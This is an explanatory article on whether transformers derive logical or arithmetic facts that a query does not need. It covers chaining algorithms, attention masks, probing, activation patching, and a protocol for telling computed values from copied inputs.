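# Whether transformers derive facts that the question does not need

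## Deduction from given premises and how a transformer's internal state is read

Deduction draws conclusions that must be true if the premises are true. Transformers are the neural networks behind ChatGPT, Claude and most other language models. They can answer many questions by deduction from premises in the prompt, the text a user gives the model. Those premises usually imply more than the question asks about. A model might derive everything they imply or only what its answer requires, and the answer could read the same in both cases. To find out which, researchers look inside the model and try to decode conclusions that the answer does not require.

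Whether a transformer derives facts the question does not need is evidence about which algorithm it runs, since standard methods of deduction differ in what they derive along the way. It also affects how much a written answer shows of the model's internal reasoning, because a model that derives everything holds conclusions in its internal state that don't appear in the answer. In *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, Vompa and Tammet (2026) trained small transformers to answer logic problems without written steps, and they warn that improving this kind of reasoning may make a system's decisions harder to audit.

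### A small problem, solved forward and backward

Suppose a prompt states one fact, A, and five rules: A→B, B→C, A→D, D→E and F→C. The arrow means "if … then", so B follows from A by the first rule. The query, the question the model has to answer about these premises, is whether C follows.

Vompa and Tammet count a statement as provable if the premises give it as a fact, or if it is the conclusion of a rule whose conditions are all provable. A rule can have several conditions, as in "if X and Y, then Z", and theirs have up to three. A, B, C, D and E are therefore provable. F is not, because it is neither a given fact nor the conclusion of any rule. F could still be true, because the answer "no" in such a system means only that the premises do not settle the matter, as Poole and Mackworth (2023) point out in *Propositional Definite Clauses*, a section of their AI textbook.

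The derivation of C runs from A to B to C. These three are the needed facts, meaning those that occur in the derivation of the answer. D and E also follow from the premises but are not used to derive C, so they are unneeded facts. F is neither needed nor unneeded because it does not follow from the premises.

Forward chaining starts from the known facts, applies every rule whose requirements they meet, adds the results to the known facts, and repeats. Backward chaining starts from the query and looks for rules that would establish it, then for rules that would establish what those rules require, until it reaches stated facts or runs out of rules. The following shows how each procedure works on the example when it follows all available rules in parallel.

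| Round | Forward chaining derives | Backward chaining asks about |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A (stated in the prompt) | C (the query) |
| 1 | B and D | B and F, either of which would give C |
| 2 | C and E | A, which would give B; F has no rule and fails |
| 3 | nothing new, so it stops | nothing more: A is a stated fact, so B and C follow |

Forward chaining visits A, B, C, D and E but not F, while backward chaining visits C, B, F and A but not D or E. A backward procedure that tries one rule at a time can skip F if it tries B→C first and succeeds. If it tries F→C first, it fails to prove F and has to backtrack.

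Poole and Mackworth work through a similar problem, in which one of two rules for a subgoal requires a statement that nothing supports. A backward search that chooses this rule fails, while the forward procedure never uses it. Their forward procedure performs exhaustive derivation, running until no rule adds anything and so deriving every fact that the premises imply, whatever the query. Because it uses each rule at most once, its running time grows in proportion to the size of the premises. Backward chaining considers only statements relevant to the query, but it may prove the same statement several times, and a pair of rules such as "a if b" and "b if a" can make it loop forever. The lecture slides *Logical agents*, which accompany Russell and Norvig's AI textbook, give the usual remedy, which is to check before pursuing a subgoal whether the search is already working on it, or has already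 proved it or failed to.

Forward chaining need not be exhaustive, though. The version in *Logical agents* stops as soon as it derives the query. It processes one known fact at a time, and in the example it starts with A and derives both B and D. If it processes B next, it derives C and stops without deriving E, but if it processes D next, it derives E before reaching C. So a model could chain forward and still not derive some of the unneeded facts.

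Rule synthesis, as Vompa and Tammet call it, can also reach C without establishing B. It joins A→B and B→C into a new rule, A→C, and then applies that rule to A. The same operation on the other branch yields A→E, which is useless for this query. Joining rules can be much quicker than chaining. If a chain of four rules led from A to E instead, two sweeps over the rules would produce A→E, while forward chaining would need four rounds. However, the number of useless joined rules can grow exponentially once rules have several requirements each.

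### What a transformer computes, and where

All of these procedures give the same answer, "yes, C follows", so the evidence has to come from inside the model. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) explains the model's internals for readers with no background in machine learning. The model splits text into tokens, which may be words or pieces of words; one of Meta's Llama models splits "Colosseum" into four. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that revise them. The successive vectors at one token position form the residual stream, in effect the model's running state at that position.

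Each layer revises the state by adding to it. In slightly simplified notation, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on models' internals, give the update as

xₗ = xₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

where xₗ is the state at one position after layer l. The term aₗ comes from attention, the component that brings in information from other token positions. The term mₗ comes from a multilayer perceptron, a small network that works on each position separately. Because layers add to the state, a result that an early layer writes there can persist for later layers to pick up.

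This is enough to carry out a deduction. In a single step, as Vompa and Tammet sketch it, attention might check across the prompt whether a rule's requirements hold, and the perceptron might then mark the rule's conclusion as proven at its own position, where the next layer can read it. If attention can do one such check per layer, each round of forward chaining takes one layer. Deriving C, which first appears in round two, would therefore take at least two. This sketch is a theoretical account of what the architecture allows, and a trained model may work less neatly.

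A model can also write out its intermediate steps. Each run of the network produces one token, which is added to the input for the next run, so a model that writes "A gives B" has B in its input from then on. It is harder to tell whether the internal state contains a conclusion that the text never mentions.

Most language models use a causal mask, which lets each position take in information from itself and earlier tokens but not from later ones. When the premises come before the query, as in most prompts, the states at the premise positions are therefore the same whether the query is C, E or anything else. If D is derived at one of those positions, the model derived it without regard to the query. This is precomputation, which means working out a result before the model has read the query or begun its answer. Backward chaining from C can begin only at the position where C appears as the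 query, or later.

The order of the premises matters too. If the prompt lists B→C before A→B, the model's state at B→C cannot reflect that B is provable, because A→B comes later. Vompa and Tammet therefore used a bidirectional mask for the problem statement, which lets every position in it attend to every other, and kept the usual left-to-right order for the answer. They compared 16 training configurations with and without this and other changes. For direct answers to problems no deeper than those in training, the bidirectional mask added 8.4 percentage points on average, with a wide margin of error (±7.1). They note that the mask is hard to adapt to conversations with several turns.

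The attention mask affects whether a conclusion found at a premise position is evidence that the model derives unneeded facts. Under a causal mask, that conclusion cannot depend on a query that comes later. It can under a bidirectional mask, if the query is within the span where attention runs both ways, so the position alone does not show whether the model derived D without using the query.

### Reading a state with a probe

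A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property from a model's internal state. Probes are usually linear, which means they take a weighted sum of the numbers in the state vector and turn the result into a prediction. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) traces the influential early use of the method to Alain and Bengio in 2017. To look for D in the running example, a researcher would write many prompts with varying premises, label each by whether D is provable, record the model's state at some layer and position, and train the probe on some of these examples. If the probe then predicts correctly on prompts that were not used in training, the state carries information about whether D is provable.

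In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer transformer with a causal mask to find paths through trees of 16 nodes. The prompt lists the tree's connections as pairs of tokens, parent first and child second. They used a linear probe to try to recover the whole pair from the state at a single position, and scored it by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalizes both false alarms and misses. At the child's position the score was 0.11 before the first layer and 1.00 after it, so the first layer had copied the parent's identity over to the child. At the parent's position the score after that layer was only 0.19, because the child comes later and the mask blocks it. The probe here reads a premise that the model has moved, before any deduction has taken place.

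A successful probe shows that information is available in the state but not that the model uses it, because the researcher trains the probe separately and the model's later layers may not use the same pattern. *Representation in large language models* (2025) makes the same distinction between what a probe can decode and what later layers use. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) cites work in which probes did well on linguistic properties that the model's training task did not require. In *Beyond Decodability* (2026), a probe on a speech model identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy (averaged so that each speaker counts equally) and the speech sounds with 70.3%. These accuracies are weak evidence of how much either property shapes the model's representation.

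It can also be unclear which property a probe has detected. *Beyond Decodability* gives the example of a probe for grammatical category that may instead be detecting individual words. A probe for "D is provable" could likewise be detecting that A and A→D are both in the prompt, so the choice of controls is important.

A probe's failure is even weaker evidence. The state may hold the information in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract, but Belinkov (2021) notes in *Probing Classifiers* that researchers often take a low score to mean that the property is missing. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* describes a nonlinear probe that recovered the syntax of sentences more accurately than comparable linear ones in several languages. So the model may have derived E even if a linear probe fails to find it.

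### Changing a state by patching

Patching replaces part of a model's internal state with the state from another input, to see how the output changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists other names for it, including causal tracing and interchange intervention.

Lincroft and colleagues illustrate activation patching with two prompts. "The Eiffel Tower is in" leads the model to predict "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in" leads it to predict "Rome". The experimenter runs both prompts and saves the states from the first, then reruns the Colosseum prompt, replacing the state at one layer and position with the one saved from the Eiffel Tower prompt. If the model now answers "Paris", that single state was enough to carry the difference between the two prompts. If it still answers "Rome", the relevant information is somewhere else, so researchers usually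 repeat the swap across many layers, positions and pairs of prompts. Barez and colleagues caution that models can store and process the same information in several places, and that even a component with a large effect may be only a small part of the mechanism.

Unneeded facts are hard to detect with this method. Suppose the model has derived D, and a researcher overwrites the state that holds it with one from a prompt in which D is not provable. The answer to "does C follow?" should stay the same, because C does not depend on D. But it would also stay the same if the model had never derived D. A patch with C as the query can therefore show that the answer does not depend on D, but not whether the model had derived D.

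Changing the query from C to E makes D a needed fact, so overwriting D should disturb the answer if the model relies on it. In a model with a causal mask and the query at the end, the states at the premise positions are identical under both queries. A patch there that disturbs the answer about E has therefore changed something that was also present when the query was C. That something may still be only the information needed to derive D, with the model completing the last step when the query requires it.

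## What counts as deriving a fact the question does not need

The running example gives A and the rules A→B, B→C, A→D, D→E and F→C, and asks about C. No chain of rules leads to C from either of the unneeded facts, D and E, so a model could ignore both without risking a wrong answer.

C would follow from the rule F→C if the prompt also stated F, but nothing establishes F.

### Unneeded facts with a route to the query

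Some unneeded facts can also be used to derive the query. Suppose the prompt also contained A→F. F would then follow from A, and C would have two derivations, one through B and one through F. An answer needs only one, so whether B or F is unneeded depends on which derivation the model uses. A researcher can avoid this ambiguity by building problems in which every provable statement has a single derivation, or by testing only facts that cannot be used to derive the query.

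Suppose instead that the extra rule were "if D and F, then C". This rule would connect D to C, but it could never apply because F fails. A backward search might still derive D before finding that F fails. The model would then have derived an unneeded fact, but that would not be evidence against backward chaining.

A rule C→G, where C is the queried fact, would add an unneeded fact, G, that follows from the answer. Exhaustive derivation reaches G, while a forward procedure that stops at C does not. However, a transformer passes every input through all its layers, so a model that has derived C by layer 2 could still derive G in layer 3.

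D and E in the original example make a cleaner test, because a backward search from C never comes across them.

### When the answer is "not provable"

A "yes" needs only one derivation, so a model that has reached C through B can ignore F. If the rule A→B were removed, C would no longer follow, and the model would have to rule out both B and F, because a "no" is correct only if every route to C fails. It could still skip D and E. Since a "no" has no derivation, such a problem has no needed facts, only statements that the search must rule out and statements that it can skip.

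Forward chaining has to derive both D and E here, because it can conclude that C is not provable only when no rule yields anything new. Vompa and Tammet used forward chaining to generate the written derivations in their training data. Derivations for provable queries end when the query appears, while those for unprovable queries continue until nothing is left to derive. They note that the effort of showing that no proof exists depends on the algorithm, and they measured the depth of an unprovable problem by the round in which forward chaining runs out of new facts. Unprovable queries are therefore useful in tests, because even a forward procedure that would stop early on a "yes" has to derive E before it can answer "no", whereas a backward search never derives E.

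### Mentions, dependencies, readiness and values

A probe trained on E may succeed by detecting any of several properties, only one of which is a derived conclusion. Arithmetic shows the difference more clearly than logic. Let A be 4, D be A plus 3, and E be twice D.

The model's state may record that the prompt mentions E. It may also record that E depends directly on D and, through D, on A. The text fixes these dependencies, so they don't change during the derivation. The state may also record whether a variable is ready to compute, which does change. D is ready from the start because A is known, and E becomes ready once D is known. The state can record E's value, 14, only if the model has added 3 to 4 and doubled the result.

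Changing A to 5 changes E to 16, but it doesn't change which variables are mentioned, which depend on which, or the order in which they can be computed. A probe for "E depends on D" or "E could be computed next" would therefore give the same output for both versions. A probe that reads E's value correctly across many such changes is detecting something that varies with that value.

In a logic problem, a statement's value is only whether it is provable, which is almost the same as whether it is ready. Once D is known, the rule D→E makes E ready, with nothing left to calculate. Dependencies are easier to separate from values. If the prompt no longer states A, D and E become unprovable but keep their dependencies.

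### What four algorithms predict for D and E

The predictions below assume that every position has access to the whole problem, including the query, and that each layer does one round of work.

| Algorithm | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Later layers | Value of D | Value of E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive forward chaining | derives B and D | derives C and E | nothing new | present from layer 1 | present from layer 2 |
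| Backward chaining | looks for B and F | looks for A, finds it stated, answers "yes" | nothing new | absent | absent |
| Backward selection, then forward chaining | marks B and F as relevant | marks A as relevant | derives B, then C | absent | absent |
| Combining rules in pairs | forms A→C and A→E | applies A to A→C and perhaps to A→E | nothing new | may be absent | present only if the model applies A to A→E |

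Exhaustive forward chaining derives every fact it can, whether or not the question needs it. If a transformer works this way, D should appear in the same layer as B, and E in the same layer as C. Krötzsch (2016) gives a small example of the unneeded work in the lecture course *Database Theory*. The numbers 1 to 5 are linked in a row, and the query is which numbers can be reached from 2. Forward chaining also derives that 4 can be reached from 1, which is irrelevant to the query.

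Backward chaining never reaches D or E. If each rule has a single condition, it may not mark B as true either, since it can answer "yes" as soon as it reaches A. If rules have several conditions, the search has to settle all of them before passing the results back up, which takes more layers.

A backward search does leave a record of its goals in the state. *Parallelism in Logic Programs* (Ramakrishnan, 1990) describes the state of such a computation as a set of facts and a set of goals. A probe could fail to distinguish the two. In the example, F is a goal from layer 1 onward but never becomes a fact, so a signal for F may show only that the search has reached it.

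#### Selecting the relevant facts before computing them

A model could also use the query to select what to compute, and then compute it forward. *Magic Sets and Other Strange Ways to Implement Logic Programs* (1986) describes a database method of this kind, called magic sets, which rewrites rules so that forward chaining generates fewer irrelevant facts.

Brass (2022), in *Logic Programming and Deductive Databases*, explains the rewriting with a query for Julia's grandparents. Ordinary forward chaining would derive every parent and grandparent relationship in the database. The rewriting adds a condition to each rule so that the rule applies only when its result is relevant to the query. The query makes Julia's parents relevant. Once the program finds that they are Eric and Fiona, their parents become relevant too, and it never looks up anyone else's. The rewritten program returns the same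 answer as the original, so the answer alone does not show which program produced it.

In the running example, the rewritten rule for D would be "if D is relevant and A holds, then D". The query makes B and F relevant but not D, so this rule does not apply. A model that finishes selecting before it starts computing needs four layers, as in the table. Magic sets can overlap the two stages by deriving B as soon as it is marked relevant, and so reach C in the third round, one round later than plain forward chaining. Ramakrishnan describes a general tension between restricting a computation and running it in parallel, because a subgoal that uses another's results to narrow its search has to wait for them.

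Neither this algorithm nor backward chaining derives D or E, so those facts cannot distinguish the two. According to *Goal-Driven Query Answering over First- and Second-Order Dependencies with Equality* (2024), forward computation with the rewritten rules simulates backward chaining on the original ones. In *SLDMagic*, another set of lecture slides, each relevance mark corresponds to a goal of the backward search, and each other derived fact corresponds to something the search proves.

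Relevance-filtered forward chaining and backward search can still differ on facts that could lead to the query but are not needed. *Magic Sets for Disjunctive Datalog Programs* (2012) describes magic sets as a method that avoids inferring facts that cannot contribute to deriving the query. The method can still infer facts that could have contributed but turn out to be superfluous. If A→F is added to the example, relevance-filtered forward chaining derives both B and F, while a backward search that tries one rule at a time can prove the query through B without deriving F.

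#### Combining rules in pairs

Rule synthesis combines rules in pairs to build longer rules before applying any facts. Each original rule covers one step. If every layer can join two rules end to end, the longest rule covers at most 2 steps after one layer, 4 after two, and 2ˡ after l. A chain of n rules therefore takes log₂ n layers of joining, rounded up, and then one application to the starting fact.

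Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, found this doubling in trained models. In their task, the model finds the previous occurrence of the current letter in a sequence, moves to the letter after it, and repeats this hop k times. They proved that a transformer with a causal mask can do this in ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers, where the brackets mean rounding down. They then trained models with two to six layers on up to 16 hops. Four layers were enough for 4 hops, five for 8 and six for 16, and the attention patterns closely matched the intermediate jumps in the proof.

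*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) describes a construction for searching graphs whose range grows exponentially with the number of layers. With k layers (at least three), the transformer can check whether one node lies within 1 + 2ᵏ⁻³ steps of another, so six layers cover 9 steps and seven cover 17. The check gives only a yes-or-no answer and does not by itself identify the shortest path.

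Saparov, Kim, He and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* that searching a graph is equivalent to finding a proof with one-condition rules. They suggest that in reasoning tasks, each fact's representation might store the facts provable from it. The representation of A would then list B, C, D and E. This list is closer to a dependency than to a value, because it would be just as correct if A were false.

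The method saves layers, but it can require wider states. Rules run in one direction only, and *Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms* (Sanford, Fatemi and colleagues, 2024) places one-directional reachability in a harder class than ordinary connectivity. Both can be solved with a number of layers that grows with the logarithm of the input size N. For connectivity, the width of the state can grow as slowly as any small power of N, but the paper's construction for one-directional reachability needs a width that grows slightly faster than the square root of N. The problem is worse when rules have several conditions. If a rule has two conditions and three rules lead to each, replacing both conditions produces nine joined rules, and the next layer multiplies them again.

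A model can join A→B and B→C into A→C, which skips B. It can therefore answer correctly without deriving B, which is a needed fact, or D, which is on the other branch.

### The position of the query

Most language models violate the assumption that every position can see the query. If the model uses a causal mask and the query comes last, the states at the premise positions are the same for every query, even though the query determines which facts are needed.

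If a probe at the premise positions reads needed facts more accurately than unneeded ones, the difference must come from the data. The model has not yet processed the question at those positions, so it cannot be concentrating on what the question requires. Needed facts might, for instance, appear more often in the prompts or take fewer steps to derive from the stated facts.

Generated problems contain regularities of this sort. In one of Vompa and Tammet's datasets, whether the query statement was provable had a correlation of 0.43 with the number of times it appeared in the problem and 0.28 with the number of rules. Adding near-identical problems with opposite answers reduced these correlations to 0.08 and 0.02. Their figures concern provable and unprovable queries, but an imbalance between needed and unneeded facts could distort a probe's results in the same way. A researcher can remove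 this imbalance by using the same premises twice, once with C as the query and once with E, which eliminates any difference at the premise positions.

*Lost in the Prompt Order* (Ok and Lee, 2026) measured how much this inability to use later text affects language models. Ok and Lee gave 21 models multiple-choice questions about a passage. Average accuracy was 69.3% when the passage came before the question and options, and 54.5% when it came last, which was about as low as with no passage. In models without a causal mask, which read the whole prompt at once, the gap was nearly zero. Ok and Lee also took the states of the answer options from the run with the passage first and patched them into the run with the passage last, which raised accuracy by 6.0 points. When the premises come first, a model can't select the relevant facts or chain backward until it reaches the query.

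The positions from the query onward are one place to compare needed and unneeded facts. Suppose a probe can decode D there when the query asks for E but not when it asks for C. The query has made a difference, but perhaps only to what the model retrieves. The model may have derived D at a premise position under both queries and copied it to the later positions only for E. If the probe finds D's value after the query but not at the premise positions, the model more likely computed it on demand, although the value may have been present earlier in a form the probe could not read.

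Putting the query first lets the activations at the premise positions depend on it. If B is then decodable at those positions and D is not, the model has probably used the query to avoid deriving D, provided that the two facts are otherwise comparable. If both are decodable, the model has derived D even though it could have used the query to rule D out. A small model trained only on prompts with the query last would need training on query-first prompts before this comparison meant much.

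Another option is to repeat the whole prompt. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports that this improved results in 47 of 70 tests and worsened none when the models were told not to reason before answering. Every position in the second copy can attend to all of the first copy, including the query. Premise positions can therefore depend on the query only in the second copy, so a researcher could compare D between the two copies.

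### From a decoded fact to an algorithm

The argument against backward chaining is that a model that only chains backward from C never derives the value of E. If a probe finds that value in the model's state, the model is therefore doing something other than chaining backward from C.

A model that only chains backward from C would not derive E, because E has no route to C. It might derive a fact on an alternative or blocked route, since a backward search can visit such facts. A model might also derive E for some other purpose, such as predicting the next words of the prompt, and still answer the query by chaining backward. A decoded E therefore shows that the model derives something unneeded, but not that it reached C by forward chaining.

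It is harder to be sure that the probe has found a value, since the probe might be computing E itself from A, A→D and D→E. The researcher might also have prompted the derivation, for example by adding the name of E to the input in order to read the state there, in which case the model may have computed E on demand. If the probe has instead picked up the joined rule A→E, it has not found a value, but the result still counts against pure backward chaining, which does not require that rule when the query is C.

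If the probe does not find E, the model may have chained backward, but it may also have chained forward with a relevance filter, stopped forward chaining before reaching E, or combined rules without applying A→E to A. Vompa and Tammet's comparison of one-condition and three-condition rules suggests that a model need not use only one algorithm.

The value of E may also be present in a form that a linear probe cannot read. Vompa and Tammet cite theoretical results on how many dimensions a state needs to hold s active features out of n possible ones. Ignoring constants, the minimum is s·log(n/s) if a nonlinear method can be used to read the features, but it rises in the worst case to (s²/log s)·log(n/s) if the method is limited to weighted sums, as a linear probe is. A model that derives everything must hold more facts at once, so its state may be especially hard for a linear probe to read.

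They also argue that the truth values of a rule's conditions have to be linearly readable, because later layers must check them. This would apply to D, the condition of D→E, but not to E, which is not a condition of any rule. A failure to find D is therefore better evidence that the model did not derive the fact than a failure to find E.

Probing for B can serve as a check on the method. If probes trained in the same way detect B but not D after the query, they evidently work on this model, and the result suggests that the model uses the query to limit what it derives. If they detect neither, the model may have derived C from A by a single combined rule or by a backward search that never marked B as true, or the probes may have failed.

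## Telling a computed fact from a copied one

A probe that predicts E's value correctly may be computing it from a copy of the premises. Suppose, as before, that D is A plus 3, E is twice D, and only A changes between prompts. Each value of A then determines the value of E, so E is 14 when A is 4 and 16 when A is 5. If the state holds only a copy of A, the probe can learn a lookup table from A to E, even though the model never added or doubled anything.

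Varying more of the inputs makes the table harder to learn, but a probe can still use copied inputs to estimate the sum, since larger inputs tend to give larger sums. Such copies are common because attention constantly moves information about earlier tokens to later positions.

### Copies at the end of the prompt

In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Shalev Merin (2026) looked for copies at the last token of grade-school math prompts, just before the answer. The models were two standard transformers, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, and two looped ones, Ouro-1.4B and Ouro-2.6B, which run the same layers up to four times. For each question, Shalev Merin wrote ten versions of the prompt that differ only in the last digit of one number. Any difference between the model's states on the ten versions must come from that digit.

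Subtracting the average of the ten states removes what the versions share. A probe trained on the remainder identified the digit in held-out questions with an accuracy of 0.79–0.88 on average in three of the models and 0.92–0.97 across the states of Ouro-1.4B. Guessing would give 0.10. A standard probe, which gets one prompt at a time, scored 0.12–0.27 on the same digit, and training on up to 45,249 questions raised the best score to only 0.52. The digit is in the state, but changing the digit alters the state far less than switching to another question does, so a standard probe mostly misses it.

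Models also keep copies of irrelevant numbers. Shalev Merin added an irrelevant sentence about a nearby park with 43 benches. In Ouro-1.4B, a probe trained on the numbers needed to solve the problems could also read the number of benches, with an accuracy of 0.78–0.97. Another probe read a color word in the same sentence with an accuracy of 0.99–1.00. Changing the number of benches altered the first token of the model's answer in at most 2.6% of cases, so the probe was reading a copy of the number, not a step toward the answer.

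The premises of an unused branch probably leave similar copies, whether or not the model derives anything from them. Copies may be especially easy to read in synthetic reasoning tasks, where prompts are very uniform. In bare questions such as "What is 247 plus 580?", the standard probe scored 0.96–1.00 on both numbers.

### Separating a sum from copies of its terms

The first step in Shalev Merin's protocol for deciding whether a state holds a computed value, such as a + b, is to find how well a probe could do with copies alone. If the state holds separate copies of a and b, a linear probe adds a score for the value of a to a score for the value of b.

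Suppose a and b are each 0 or 1, and the probe has to tell whether their sum is odd. The sum is odd for (0, 1) and (1, 0), and even for (0, 0) and (1, 1). The two odd cases have the same total score as the two even cases, because each total includes the score for every value of a and b once. The probe therefore can't score both odd cases above zero and both even cases below it, so it gets at most three of the four right. If a probe on the model's state gets all four right, the model has combined a and b somehow.

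With larger numbers, Shalev Merin trains the same probe on artificial codes that contain only the separate digits. That probe's accuracy is the copy ceiling, and only accuracy above it counts as evidence that the model computed the fact. In most of the tests, the probe predicts the remainder of a + b after division by 5 instead of the last digit, because the sum and difference of two whole numbers are always both odd or both even. For 7 and 4, for example, they are 11 and 3. A probe for the last digit of one could therefore be more accurate by using a code for the other. The remainders after division by 5, here 1 and 3, have no such link.

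#### Swapping plus for minus

A network can combine two numbers without adding them. It might give every pair of numbers its own code, and a probe could then learn which codes go with which sum. The probe could learn to read off the numbers' difference equally well. Three pairs illustrate how a computed sum differs from such a code.

| a and b | a + b | a − b |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 and 2 | 4 | 0 |
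| 4 and 2 | 6 | 2 |

Part of the state should be the same for (3, 1) and (2, 2) if it holds the sum, and for (3, 1) and (4, 2) if it holds the difference. Shalev Merin therefore writes each problem in two versions, one in which a friend "gave her" some stickers and one in which the friend "took" them. If a model computes the intermediate result, its states should group by sum in the first version and by difference in the second.

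To measure this, Shalev Merin first removes everything that copies of the inputs explain, then calculates what share of the remaining variation each grouping explains. On plus problems, D₊ is the share for a + b minus the share for a − b. On minus problems, D₋ is the reverse. Their average is

I = (D₊ + D₋) / 2

A state that always favors sums, whatever the problem, has a higher D₊ and an equally lower D₋, so the preference cancels out.

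Random mixtures can produce a positive I by chance, so the test needs a threshold. Shalev Merin built 420 sets of artificial states that contain copies of the inputs and a random mixture of them, but no term for the sum or difference. The test uses the ratio of I to N, the average share for whichever grouping the problem needs. The largest ratio in these states was 0.19, and Shalev Merin set the threshold at 0.30, about one and a half times as high. The test also requires both D₊ and D₋ to be positive.

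Ouro-1.4B passed this test on problems of the form a ± b − c, at the position just before the answer's last digit. On plus problems, the sum explained 0.006 of the remaining variation and the difference explained 0.004. On minus problems, the sum explained 0.001 and the difference explained 0.008. This gives a D₊ of 0.002, a D₋ of 0.007 and an I of 0.0045. N is 0.007, so the ratio is about 0.64 (0.63 from the unrounded values). This is above the threshold, but the signal is a very small part of the state.

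An intermediate sum that a probe finds in a model's state may also have another source. One problem starts with 30 stickers, adds 30 and takes away 13, which leaves 47. The intermediate sum is 60, which is also the answer plus the 13 stickers taken away. No probe can distinguish a state that holds the intermediate sum from one that combines the answer with a copy of 13.

#### Replacing the value but not the copy

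The last step, which Shalev Merin calls a clamp, tests whether the model uses the value. Shalev Merin replaces the part of the state that encodes a + b with the same part from another problem and checks whether the output changes to match.

The directions that encode a sum overlap with those that encode its terms, so the clamp could change the output by changing a copied digit. Shalev Merin therefore removes the copy's directions from what the clamp replaces, so the original copy stays in place. This can change the conclusion. In a re-test of a claim by Kudo and colleagues about when models compute sub-answers, the clamp changed the sub-answer that the model wrote in 30% of pairs when it also replaced the copy, and in 2% when it didn't.

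Replacing the whole state shows whether the position matters, and replacing random directions shows how often the output changes by accident. The value counts as used if the clamp changes the output at least 10 percentage points more often than the random replacement does. In Ouro-1.4B, an earlier form of the clamp without the copy removal changed the answer in about 4% of pairs, compared with 0.3% for random directions, so it is unresolved whether the model uses the sum there.

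### Testing the protocol on known cases

To check that the protocol can detect a computed value, Shalev Merin tried it where the model must have one. Qwen2.5-7B solved two-step problems by writing a short chain such as "b = 5, a = 6". Clamping just before the model wrote b made it write the other problem's b in 61% of pairs. Clamping at the written digit of b changed a, which the model wrote four tokens later, in 81% of pairs. Random directions had no effect in either case. These are easy tests, because b is either the next token or already written.

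The original version of the plus-minus swap, which compared probe accuracies instead of shares of variation, failed its test. Just before the model wrote b, it gave an I of 0.017, below its threshold of 0.05. Shalev Merin traced the failure to the probes' accuracy at that position, which was 0.99–1.00 even for random functions of the two numbers, so accuracy could not distinguish the right operation. The version based on shares then passed two new tests, with ratios of 0.65 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.48 in Mistral-7B, and none of 420 new artificial mixtures passed it. However, the result was unclear three tokens before the model wrote b, so an unclear result does not mean that the value is absent.

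A harder case is a value that the model uses but never writes. Shalev Merin asked Qwen2.5-7B for the capital of the country containing a given city, so the country is the bridge entity that links the city to the capital. The clamp at the city's last token changed the answer to the other country's capital in 79% of pairs. A readout at the prompt's last token identified the country with 0.92–1.00 accuracy from layer 12 onward, yet replacing the whole state there had no effect through layer 20. The model uses the country at the city's token, but it does not use the readable copy at the end of the prompt.

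Shalev Merin also trained five small transformers on a task with an intermediate value that they had to use eight tokens later. The clamp detected the value where the models used it. The swap test was positive at those positions, but also at others where the value was readable and the clamp found no use. It also gave one false alarm in 270 artificial mixtures. A positive swap result is therefore evidence that a value is present, but testing whether the model uses it requires the clamp.

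### Facts that the answer does not depend on

Clamping an unneeded fact, like patching it in any other way, should leave the current answer unchanged whether or not the model has derived the fact. The parts of the protocol that detect whether a value is present can still apply. In one respect they work better for unneeded facts, because the answer does not depend on the fact and so cannot serve as a proxy for it, as it did in the sticker problem.

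A researcher could put the sum on a branch that the query does not use, vary both of its terms, and swap plus for minus on that branch only. If the model's state changed with the operation clearly enough to meet the threshold, the model would probably have computed a fact it did not need. Shalev Merin did not run this test. A negative result would mean little unless the same test could detect a needed sum at a similar distance.

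One of Shalev Merin's measurements comes close to showing that a model computes a sum the question does not need. In problems of the form a + b − c, the solution does not use a + c, but probes could read it in Ouro-1.4B. Probe accuracy for a + c peaked at 0.46 above the copy ceiling after the second loop and fell to 0.09 above it after the fourth, while accuracy for a + b peaked at 0.45 above it after the third loop and was still 0.22 above it after the fourth. This does not establish that the model computed a + c and then discarded it, because every combination of the numbers that Shalev Merin checked became easier to read in the second half of each loop, which is what general mixing would produce, and there was no plus-minus swap for a + c.

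The small transformers give a clearer negative result. Shalev Merin trained five more on prompts with the same tokens but an answer that never requires the intermediate value. Probes decoded that value no better than they decoded random functions of the inputs, and the swap test found no sign of it. These models did not compute a value that training never required. The result may not extend to facts that some queries need and others don't, because training does reward the ability to derive those.

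### Changing the question but not the premises

If a model has a causal mask and the question comes after the premises, it can answer several questions from the same premise states. Language models normally store these states in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. Li (2026), in *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, confirmed that changing a later part of the prompt leaves the earlier cache entries exactly the same.

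*A Implies B* (2024) used this kind of change to find the parts of a model that carry out a deduction. Each prompt gave two rules, such as "A or B implies C" and "D implies E", then the facts, then a question about either C or E. Switching the question changed the first token of the correct proof. The researchers copied the outputs of attention heads (the separate units within an attention layer) from one run into the other and looked for heads whose copied outputs changed the model's choice.

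In Gemma-2-9B, 13 heads accounted for about 94% of the model's preference for the right token. Some located the rule the question asked about, and others passed this information on, looked up the relevant fact or chose the answer. The researchers call the reasoning "lazy" because these heads are active mainly after the question. They contrast it with small three-layer models trained on the same task, where a partial answer was already readable in the second layer.

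This evidence for lazy reasoning doesn't rule out that the model derived both C and E while reading the facts. The search finds parts whose activity differs between the two questions, and activity at the premise positions can't differ. Even if the model had derived both conclusions there, the search would find only the later heads that select one of them. The heads that look up facts concentrate on the sentence stating the relevant fact, which suggests that they retrieve a premise. But the rules come before the facts in these prompts, so the state at "A is true" could already include the conclusion that C is true.

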